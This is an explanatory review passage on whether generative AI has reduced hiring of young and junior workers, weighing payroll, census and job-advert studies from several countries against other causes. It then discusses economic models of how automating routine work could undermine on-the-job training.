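US government records of employers and their workers provide a check that doesn't depend on ADP's clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups these records by industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appeared in most sectors,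 and young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. The records identify workers' industries but not their occupations, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed.

Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because the rate is hires divided by employees, and there were fewer young employees. If an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 100 each quarter, its hiring rate is 10%. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 88, the rate is still 10%, but it hires 12 fewer young people each quarter.

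The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds a similar pattern in permanent contracts in France. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the fall as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% drop in junior hiring for office occupations.

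These are large numbers, but fewer contracts are also ending in France, which reduces the need for new hires. If a company with 100 junior jobs loses 15 juniors a year instead of 20, it needs only 15 replacements. Its hiring falls by a quarter, but it still employs 100 juniors. Bergeaud and colleagues found no discernible fall in total headcount, but that figure covers all ages, so the share of older staff may still have risen. Some young people may also have received temporary contracts instead of permanent ones.

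Fewer openings hurt people looking for their first job, even if total employment doesn't fall. The company in the example trains five fewer newcomers a year, while the juniors who stay longer get more practice. An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo found that AI-related changes had come mainly through hiring and entry rather than job losses among existing workers.

Household surveys provide weaker evidence of a fall in hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, to measure how often 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job. The share starting work in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while the share entering the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically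 significant difference. There was no such fall among workers over 25. The young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, gone back to education or found other work.

### Why unemployment figures show so little

Unemployment has risen by about the same amount since 2022 in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, puts the rise at 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory, using their own exposure measure, also found no significant difference between exposed and unexposed workers. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

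The unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey to examine whether things got worse for the next group of graduates that summer. It covers 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is normally nearly two points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because so many new graduates are looking for work, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

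They found no spike, and unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. They think 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for any effect on graduates to be detectable.

This result and the payroll study's seem to conflict because they measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, while the payroll study would show one fewer young person employed in an exposed occupation. First-time jobseekers are also hard to include in studies that compare unemployment by occupation, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job. Someone who has never worked has no occupation, so they don't count as exposed.

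Official unemployment figures also leave out people who have stopped looking for work. If 80 out of 100 young people have jobs and five are looking, the unemployment rate is 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. If two of the five give up, the rate falls to 3.6%, although nobody has found a job. Fairlie and Wu therefore also counted graduates as unemployed if they said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. Discouraged graduates therefore don't explain why the results differ.

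Fairlie and Wu's choice of comparison years may explain part of the difference. The summers of 2023, 2024 and 2025 all came after ChatGPT's release, and the gap in ADP's records had already reached 15% by July 2025. If hiring has weakened gradually, their baseline already includes much of the decline. Their study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline since 2022.

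Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the Current Population Survey, but the results were very noisy because dividing respondents by age and occupation left very small groups. Even in ADP's records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, so the effect on unemployment could be small however much their mix of jobs changed.

### Young people in less exposed jobs

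A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the country's decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics, a news site that covered the study.

Some US figures support the same conclusion. *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, by the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), looks at the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who have a job, which, unlike the unemployment rate, isn't distorted when people stop looking for work. That share has fallen for young people with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. Excluding students makes little difference. Some young people without degrees may have lost jobs in call centres and data entry to AI, but EIG calculates that these two occupations employed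 less than 3% of young workers before ChatGPT was released, too few to explain the overall fall in employment.

*Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), another US think tank, reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. This is consistent with the payroll study, because an occupation can grow while employing fewer beginners. In ADP's records, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% overall even though it fell among 22- to 25-year-olds. EPI blames much of young graduates' difficulty on a low rate of hiring, since people without a job depend on new openings far more than people who have one.

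Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found this general slowdown, with hiring rates in ADP's records falling since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. A drop in youth hiring is therefore weak evidence about AI unless it is larger in exposed occupations, as it was in both the ADP and the French data.

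## Is AI the cause of the fall in junior hiring?

AI is probably one cause of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has shown how much of the fall it explains. The other possible causes are higher interest rates, the end of a pandemic hiring boom, a change in US tax law, remote work and a weaker market for graduates. Most of these affect the same office jobs as AI, which makes their effects hard to separate. Something other than AI must have started the decline, because US employers began advertising fewer jobs in AI-exposed occupations in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But it is harder to explain without AI why young workers in these occupations were still falling further behind in 2026, after interest rates had come down.

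### Interest rates

In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its sharpest increases in US interest rates in four decades. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame these increases for most of young workers' difficulties. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but their evidence on timing is strong. In a database of 238 million online job adverts, adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. By June 2023, almost half of the decline in young people's employment as software engineers and customer service agents had already happened. OpenAI didn't let other companies build ChatGPT into their software until March 2023, and it didn't release a version with data protection for businesses until that August.

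Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it affects only young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. Everyone gets a year older, which leaves no 22-year-olds and cuts the number of workers aged 22 to 25 from 400 to 300. The number aged 26 to 30 stays at 500, because last year's 25-year-olds replace the people who turned 31. Consistent with this, adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022.

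*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, the opposite of what we would expect if rates were responsible. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August revision of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and the gap in young people's employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changed. However, they took their sensitivity figures from an earlier study by Gregor Zens and co-authors, who estimated them from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods. The figures may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies or banks.

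They also argue that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because employment changes gradually after hiring falls. If an occupation takes on 80 people aged 22 each year instead of 100, and nobody leaves before turning 26, its number of 22- to 25-year-olds falls from 400 to 380, then 360, 340 and 320. If hiring fell once in 2022 and stayed low, the gap could therefore keep widening until 2026. But an explanation based on interest rates would still have to account for why hiring didn't recover when rates came down.

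In the February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded part of the argument about timing. When they compared jobs within the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. The 2024 date is also uncertain, because their within-firm estimates weakened when they improved the data that summer.

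Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to separate the two explanations. If interest rates were responsible, adverts for occupations exposed to AI should have fallen behind others from April, rather than only after November, as they would if AI were the cause. In 4.6 million adverts from Sweden's largest recruitment site, those for the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 12% relative to the rest after the rate rise. They fell by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, but this second drop was not statistically significant.

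Lodefalk and colleagues used a register of everyone employed in Sweden to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%. Most of the fall among young workers came in 2024 and 2025. Employers seem to have advertised nearly as many posts as before but filled fewer of them with young people. Interest rates are a poor explanation for this, because comparing jobs within an employer removes the effect of anything that affects all its staff equally.

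The Swedish test also has weaknesses. Higher rates take time to affect hiring, so some of their effect would have come after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. With the exposure ratings common in US studies, more of the fall in adverts came after the release. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged before the release, by about as much as the average change afterwards. For young workers, however, the earlier trend ran in the opposite direction.

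In Finland, by contrast, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2025) used data on all wage earners and found no significant change in employment or pay in exposed occupations over the two years after ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk and colleagues report that a later Finnish study, which like theirs compared jobs within employers, found no effect on young people either.

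The fall in junior hiring may be part of a wider slump affecting all young people. Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* reports that US teenage unemployment has risen 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent graduates. Yet at most 8% of working teenagers are in the occupations most exposed to AI. The article suggests that uncertainty about tariffs, wars and interest rates has made employers reluctant to hire anyone. That could explain why young people in general are struggling, but not why those in exposed occupations have done worse than other people their age.

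### Overhiring and taxes at technology companies

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023, so the fall in junior hiring might be the end of a boom. ADP's payroll records partly support this. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones, partly because office jobs were better protected from the pandemic. This relative gain had disappeared by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that young people's employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before generative AI, and that their results can't be read as the effect of AI.

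But the decline didn't stop there, as it should have if it were only a return to normal. The most exposed occupations fell a further 17 points behind. Some overshoot is plausible, because a company that hired two years' worth of juniors in 2021 may skip a later intake. But that effect should have faded by 2026, when everyone who was 22 to 25 in 2021 had left the age group. Leaving out computer occupations also makes almost no difference to the estimated gap, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

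A change in US tax law could also have reduced junior hiring. From 2022, it stopped companies from deducting all their research spending, including the cost of developing software, in the year they spent it. Suppose a company sells software for 100 and pays its developers 90. Before the change, it paid tax on a profit of 10. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it can subtract only 18 in the first year and pays tax on 82. At a tax rate of 21%, it owes about 17, which is more than its profit of 10. That gave companies a good reason to hire fewer developers, but it doesn't explain why young people's employment also fell in jobs exposed to AI outside technology.

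### Remote work

Beginners are harder to supervise from a distance, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less help. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) cite research in which software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked near their colleagues, and the youngest benefited most. They also cite an estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates since 2019.

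The effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring are hard to separate because both affect largely the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler compared the two factors using 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Each factor, analysed alone, predicts a fall in the proportion of new hires who are junior. By 2025, this proportion had dropped by about 5 percentage points in occupations well suited to remote work, such as financial analyst, relative to poorly suited ones, such as carpenter. When they included both factors in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

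They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller proportion of juniors than firms that had a similar mix of occupations but hadn't advertised it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and got a different result. Adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. Exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and adverts and infer seniority partly from the position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and workers' ages.

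Job adverts in Sweden don't fit the remote-work explanation well. Relative to other occupations, adverts for those most exposed to AI fell by about 21% after ChatGPT's release among jobs that can't be done from home, but hardly at all among jobs that can. The two explanations may overlap, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote staff were more likely to adopt generative AI later, so an analysis that controls for remote work may also remove part of AI's effect.

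### Education

Accounting for education reduces the estimated gap far more than accounting for any other factor. The table shows the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Difference, percentage points | Statistically significant? |
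|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work | −15.2 | Yes |
| Proportion of workers with a degree | −9.1 | Only at the 10% level |
| All three | −8.0 | No |

With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both no gap and a gap as large as the unadjusted one.

The right figure depends on why education matters. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Junior hiring would then have fallen in exposed occupations because they employ many graduates, and the smaller estimate would be more accurate. Or AI may be replacing the codified knowledge that people learn at university. If so, education is part of how AI affects hiring, and adjusting for it hides some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the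 two estimates as the ends of a range.

The range is hard to narrow because exposed and unexposed occupations overlap so little in education. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, a difference that education can't explain. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made little difference. This second result counts against AI as the main cause, although few of those occupations have low exposure, which limits the comparison.

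### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

An occupation's exposure doesn't show whether its employers have adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't identify adopters because ADP's records are anonymous, but they can compare states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of the workforce, and fell least where use was lowest. States differ in many other ways, so comparisons between firms are more useful.

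Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London compared UK firms using records of 75 million periods of employment, according to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. Eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, the firms most exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5%. Junior positions fell by 5.8%, PoliticsHome reports. The paper is from 2025, but Singh (2026) describes the research as still under way in May 2026 in the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*.

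This study measures how exposed a firm's work is to AI, not whether the firm uses it, though people often cite it as evidence about firms that adopted AI. The result could therefore partly reflect remote work, as Lambert and Schindler argue about such studies in general. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey later analysed job adverts in 39 countries. Adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).

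**US adopters.** *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, last revised May 2026) compares US firms that adopted generative AI with other firms. It uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million people at 281,111 firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others within six quarters. As in the payroll data, the decline came mainly from reduced hiring. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015.

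The fall began in early 2023, which is odd because most of these firms hadn't yet placed such an advert. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline may be temporary.

To test the timing, they also tracked each firm before and after its own first advert. Junior employment showed no significant difference in the two years before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence that adoption matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms acted in anticipation, which should have produced a decline before the advert. Both results could be right if the early fall came mainly from the first firms to adopt.

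Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (March 2026) found no such effect in Denmark. An earlier version was called *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay. Early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired as many early-career workers, relative to their earlier hiring, as workplaces that didn't. The effect on workers' earnings was also close to zero, and they ruled out an average change of more than 2%.

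The Danish and US studies may disagree because they define adoption differently. The Danish study counts any employer initiative on chatbots, even just telling staff they may use them, and most employers in these occupations had one. The US study counts firms that had advertised for someone to integrate AI, a much bigger commitment that under 4% had made. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before much of the recent improvement in AI agents. Even at Danish workplaces with no initiative, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work, so the study compares more AI use with less, rather than with none.

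### Why adopters are a poor comparison

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did already differed from other firms. The US adopters averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About 24% of adopters were in the information industry, compared with 6% of other firms, and 47% of their juniors worked in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 22% at other firms. A slump in software would therefore have hurt adopters more even if AI had no effect.

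Hosseini and Lichtinger dealt with part of this problem by comparing firms within the same industry. They also found no sign that junior employment at firms that adopted AI had reacted differently to earlier surprises in monetary policy. Changes inside a firm are harder to rule out. A new chief executive who wants a smaller, more experienced staff might stop recruiting graduates and hire an AI specialist in the same year.

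In the Danish records for 2024, people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used one nor been encouraged to. The whole difference existed before ChatGPT's release, so a comparison using only 2024 data could misleadingly suggest that AI raises pay.

Comparisons between firms also miss any effect on firms that haven't adopted AI but expect to. Suppose an adopter and a non-adopter each employ 100 juniors, and both stop replacing leavers because they expect AI to do more of the work. If both end up with 90, the comparison shows no effect, although expectations about AI have removed 20 jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero, but they think the effect is small in Denmark, partly because almost none of the workers who didn't use chatbots thought AI had changed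 their earnings.

### When junior posts change

Firms can also keep a junior post but change what it involves. A bank that used to advertise for a graduate to prepare spreadsheets might now want someone with two years' experience to check spreadsheets made by AI. Lambert and Schindler would count both adverts as open to people with limited experience, which they define as up to three years, but a new graduate could apply only for the first. If the bank also gave the post a grander title, it might count as senior in the data used by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who checked for this and found no meaningful change in how job titles matched seniority at firms that adopted AI. Payroll records include workers' ages, which avoids the problem, but they can't show whether a 23-year-old's work has changed.

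Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate the AI exposure of the tasks in 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52% of the fall in average exposure came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of job. Another 39.5% came from adverts for the same kinds of job listing fewer exposed tasks, and the rest came from the two changes combined. For senior posts, the change in which jobs employers advertised accounted for about 71% of the fall, while for junior posts the two changes contributed more evenly. Counting junior adverts therefore misses a good part of the change, because a count doesn't capture changes in the tasks listed.

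Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar change at firms that adopted AI. After ChatGPT's release, exposed tasks became less common in these firms' junior adverts than in other firms', but there was no such change in their senior adverts. Senior tasks did not measurably move into junior adverts either, which casts some doubt on the hope that AI will let beginners take on more advanced work sooner. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) seems to suggest otherwise, reporting that the most exposed junior roles are seven times more likely than the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills such as leadership. But that compares different occupations, and adverts for junior consultants probably mentioned leadership more often than adverts for junior roofers long before ChatGPT.

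The number of job adverts may also have become a less reliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies that they are less committed to filling.

### What would identify AI's effect

A company with 400 branches could give AI tools to 200 of them, chosen at random, and count how many juniors each branch hired over the next three years. The two groups would start out alike, on average, in management, use of remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. The best-known experiments with AI measure how quickly or how well people complete their work, which doesn't show how many people employers will hire.

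Even this experiment would miss some effects. The branches without the tools might hire fewer juniors because they expected to get the tools soon. Young people the company turned away might also find similar jobs elsewhere, and researchers would need to follow whole labour markets to see this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of everyone's employment, age and occupation. Sweden's register comes close, but it doesn't record which employers use AI.

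Without an experiment, researchers can test what each explanation predicts. If remote work is responsible, junior hiring should recover at firms that call their staff back to the office, even if they keep using AI. If AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall first in occupations where AI has just become able to do the junior tasks. For example, a new model that can reliably reconcile accounts should reduce the hiring of junior bookkeepers before it reduces the hiring of junior recruiters.

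## Why do firms train novices, and how could automation end it?

Training a beginner is risky for a firm because she can leave and take her new skills with her. Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, set out the problem in the 1960s. A firm will pay to teach skills that only it can use, such as how its own software works. If it pays to teach skills that other firms also value, those firms can hire the worker away without having paid for her training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of Goldman Sachs spending millions on analysts whom JPMorgan could then hire.

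Novices can solve this problem by paying for their own training, which they do by accepting less than their work is worth. In offices, much of that work is routine. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. At those rates, 500 hours bring in $200,000 to $300,000, which helps pay for her salary and the time senior lawyers spend correcting her work.

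### What happens when AI does the routine work

The following figures are invented. A novice's routine work is worth $50,000 a year to a firm, and teaching her takes $20,000 worth of her senior colleagues' time. The firm can pay her up to $30,000 without losing money, enough to cover her living costs of $28,000. Then AI becomes able to do the same work for $5,000.

| Per year | Before AI | With AI |
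|---|---|---|
| Value of the novice's routine work | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of teaching her | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Most the firm can pay her | $30,000 | −$15,000 |
| Her living costs | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Left over | $2,000 | −$43,000 |

The firm won't pay anyone more than $5,000 for work that AI does for $5,000. The novice would therefore have to pay the firm $15,000 a year to train her, and find another $28,000 to live on. Three years of this would cost her $129,000.

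The training might still be a good investment. If it raised her pay by $20,000 a year for thirty years, she would earn an extra $600,000. But few beginners have $129,000, and banks are reluctant to lend it because they can't repossess her skills if she doesn't repay. The arrangement also stops working long before the price of AI falls to $5,000, because the novice in this example can't cover her living costs once AI does the work for less than $48,000.

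### A race between beginners' work and experts' output

AI can also make training more valuable by raising experts' output. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models both effects. In the model, the novice has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The expert therefore teaches her slowly, because a novice who had learned everything would leave.

A simplified version of the model shows how slowly. Suppose the novice hands over everything she produces during training and keeps everything she produces afterwards. A fully trained worker produces H a year, and people discount future income at a rate r. The novice will stay only if finishing her training is worth at least as much to her as leaving with what she already knows. The most the expert can let her produce at any point is therefore

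novice's output = H × e^(−r × years of training left)

Here e is Euler's number, about 2.718. The novice's output grows at the rate r, which exactly offsets the discounting, so every year of training is worth the same to the expert in today's money. If training lasts T years, the total is

value to the expert = T × H × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the expert more years of free work, but the novice has to start with less knowledge and produces less per year. The expert gains most when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 10%, training lasts ten years, and the novice starts out producing H/e, or 37% of what an expert produces.

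Suppose AI can produce an amount A a year by itself. A novice who produces less than A is of no use, so the expert has to bring her up to that level before she can work in exchange for further training. If H is more than e times A, she would have started above A anyway, and nothing changes. Otherwise the expert has less left to teach her in exchange for work, so the training gets shorter.

| AI alone produces | A trained expert produces | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the expert |
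|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | – | 10 years | $736,000 |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 4 | 10 years | $736,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $693,000 |
| $160,000 | $200,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | $357,000 |
| $160,000 | $300,000 | 1.9 | 6.3 years | $1,006,000 |

The expert still has to subtract the cost of taking on a novice. If that cost is $500,000, training a novice stops being profitable when AI alone produces $160,000 and an expert produces $200,000. It becomes profitable again if AI also raises the expert's output to $300,000.

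Garicano and Rayo prove that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI whenever a trained worker using AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone. Below that ratio, further advances in AI could end training, but may not. In the last row of the table, the ratio is only 1.9 and training is still worth more than before AI.

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo applies the model to law firms, where junior lawyers do simple work in exchange for training. Those who no longer do this work start on more advanced work and finish their training sooner, so the partners earn less from each of them.

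Shorter training is good for novices who still get a place. In the model, training takes ten years only because the expert wants more cheap work from the novice, so a novice who finishes in seven is better off. The danger is that experts stop offering places. The simplified version may understate that danger, because it counts all of a novice's output as the expert's gain once the novice is better than AI. If the firm could use AI for the same job, it would gain only the difference between the novice's output and the AI's.

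### Learning from the best experts

The economist Enrique Ide has modelled how automation affects knowledge across an economy. People in his model spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts, and each novice acquires the skill of the expert she works for. Every expert's project involves a fixed number of routine tasks, which machines and novices share. Each project needs several novices, so there are only enough novices for the best experts to run projects, and the next generation learns only from those experts.

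Suppose an economy has 12 novices and 12 experts, and the best four experts have skills of 100, 90, 80 and 70. If each project needs one expert and four novices, the top three experts run projects, and novices learn from experts with an average skill of 90. If automation cuts the number of novices per project to three, the fourth expert can run a project too. Output rises at once, and all 12 novices still have jobs. But three of them now work for the fourth expert, so the average skill of the experts that novices learn from drops to 85.

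In the latest version of the model, long-run growth depends on this number of novices per expert:

growth in output per generation = (novices per expert)^θ

The number θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5 and a generation lasts 20 years, a drop from 2.2 to 2 novices per expert lowers annual growth from 2% to 1.75%. Automation can therefore raise output immediately and still make later generations poorer than they would have been, even if entry-level employment does not fall. Ide proves that such automation lowers overall welfare if society gives enough weight to those later generations.

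Two things could prevent this outcome in the model. First, machines may free enough of the experts' time for them to run more projects. If each of the top three experts in the example could run a third more projects, they would again employ all 12 novices between them. Second, AI could help experts come up with new ideas, which later generations would learn.

Some evidence suggests that a person's first employer affects their later career. Paul Oyer found that economists who graduated when universities were hiring less started at lower-ranked institutions, which had a lasting effect on their research output.

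### How much growth could be lost?

Ide estimated the possible loss with an earlier version of the model. In that version, a novice ends up with the best skill among the experts she met, or with her own idea if it is better. He assumed that annual growth starts at 2%, a generation lasts 20 years, and 65% of growth comes from people learning what others already know. He presents the results as an illustration, not a forecast.

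| Share of novices' tasks that AI takes over | Annual growth lost, if θ is 0.5 | Annual growth lost, if θ is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.02 points |
| 15% | 0.17 points | 0.05 points |
| 30% | 0.35 points | 0.10 points |

Even small losses would eventually outweigh the immediate gains. By Ide's formula, slower learning would take about 13 years to cancel the 0.7% productivity gain that Acemoglu forecast from using AI for roughly 5% of tasks. It would take about 20 years to cancel the 7% gain that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast from using AI for about 30% of tasks.

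The results depend heavily on θ, as the table shows, and on the assumption that learning from others accounts for 65% of growth. If that share is 50%, the largest loss in the θ = 0.5 column falls from 0.35 to 0.20 points. If it is 80%, the loss rises to 0.54 points.

The basis for the 65% is weak. Two studies attributed an estimated 25% and 40% of growth in rich economies to technology spreading between countries. Ide took the midpoint and doubled it, assuming that knowledge spreading within a country matters just as much. But a US carmaker copying a Japanese production method is a different process from a junior learning from a senior colleague. Ide also left out learning between colleagues at the same level and any new kinds of junior work that AI might create, and he accepts that both omissions could make his estimates too high.

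His numbers also rule out the worst outcome in his theory, in which each generation knows less than the one before until hardly any expertise is left. In the earlier version, this happens when machines are cheap enough, but only if people have too few ideas of their own to keep knowledge growing. With the numbers behind the θ = 0.5 column, growth would still be about 0.6% a year even if machines did all entry-level work.

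### Why no single firm bears the loss

A firm that automates its junior work keeps the savings but bears little of the loss when novices go untrained. If a trained worker's skills are useful elsewhere, other employers will bid up her pay until she receives most of what those skills are worth. The loss therefore falls mainly on the worker who goes untrained, on the employers who would later have hired her, and on the novices she would have taught. She would have good reason to pay the firm to keep the junior work for her, but she can't afford to. The novices she would have taught may still be at school, and so unable to pay the firm either.

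*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which would apply even if novices could afford to pay. When a bank decides whether to automate its spreadsheets, it compares the cost of AI with the pay of all the analysts who would otherwise prepare them. One analyst can't change that decision by offering to work for less. Many workers and firms would have to act together, and nobody organises them.

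They point out that this gap between private and social returns is missing from Garicano and Rayo's model. In that model, the expert and the novice decide whether training is worthwhile to them, and their decision affects nobody else. In Ide's model, the gap exists because novices can't accept a wage below zero and have no other way to pay for what they learn.

In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, workers learn from the tasks they do and eventually become managers, who create new tasks for later workers. If people can learn a lot on the job, the same economy can end up in either of two situations.

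| | High learning | Low learning |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of beginners' tasks | Limited | Extensive or complete |
| Beginners' pay | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of cheaper AI | Managers create more new tasks, so people learn more | Firms automate more, so people learn less |
| Lifetime welfare of someone starting work | Higher | Lower |

Low pay for beginners gives firms less reason to automate, which leaves beginners more work to learn from. Firms earn about the same profit whether beginners learn a lot or a little, so they have little to gain by leaving the low-learning situation, and workers bear almost all of the loss. The model doesn't show which situation real economies are in or heading towards. It does suggest that cheap AI need not damage training, since the same fall in the price of AI can increase learning or nearly end it.

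### Is routine work really what teaches?

All of these models assume that people become experts by doing beginners' work, but this is true of only some tasks. A junior lawyer learns from listing contract clauses because a senior lawyer marks up her list, but she learns very little from numbering the pages. If AI numbers the pages and she spends the time on more lists, she will learn faster.

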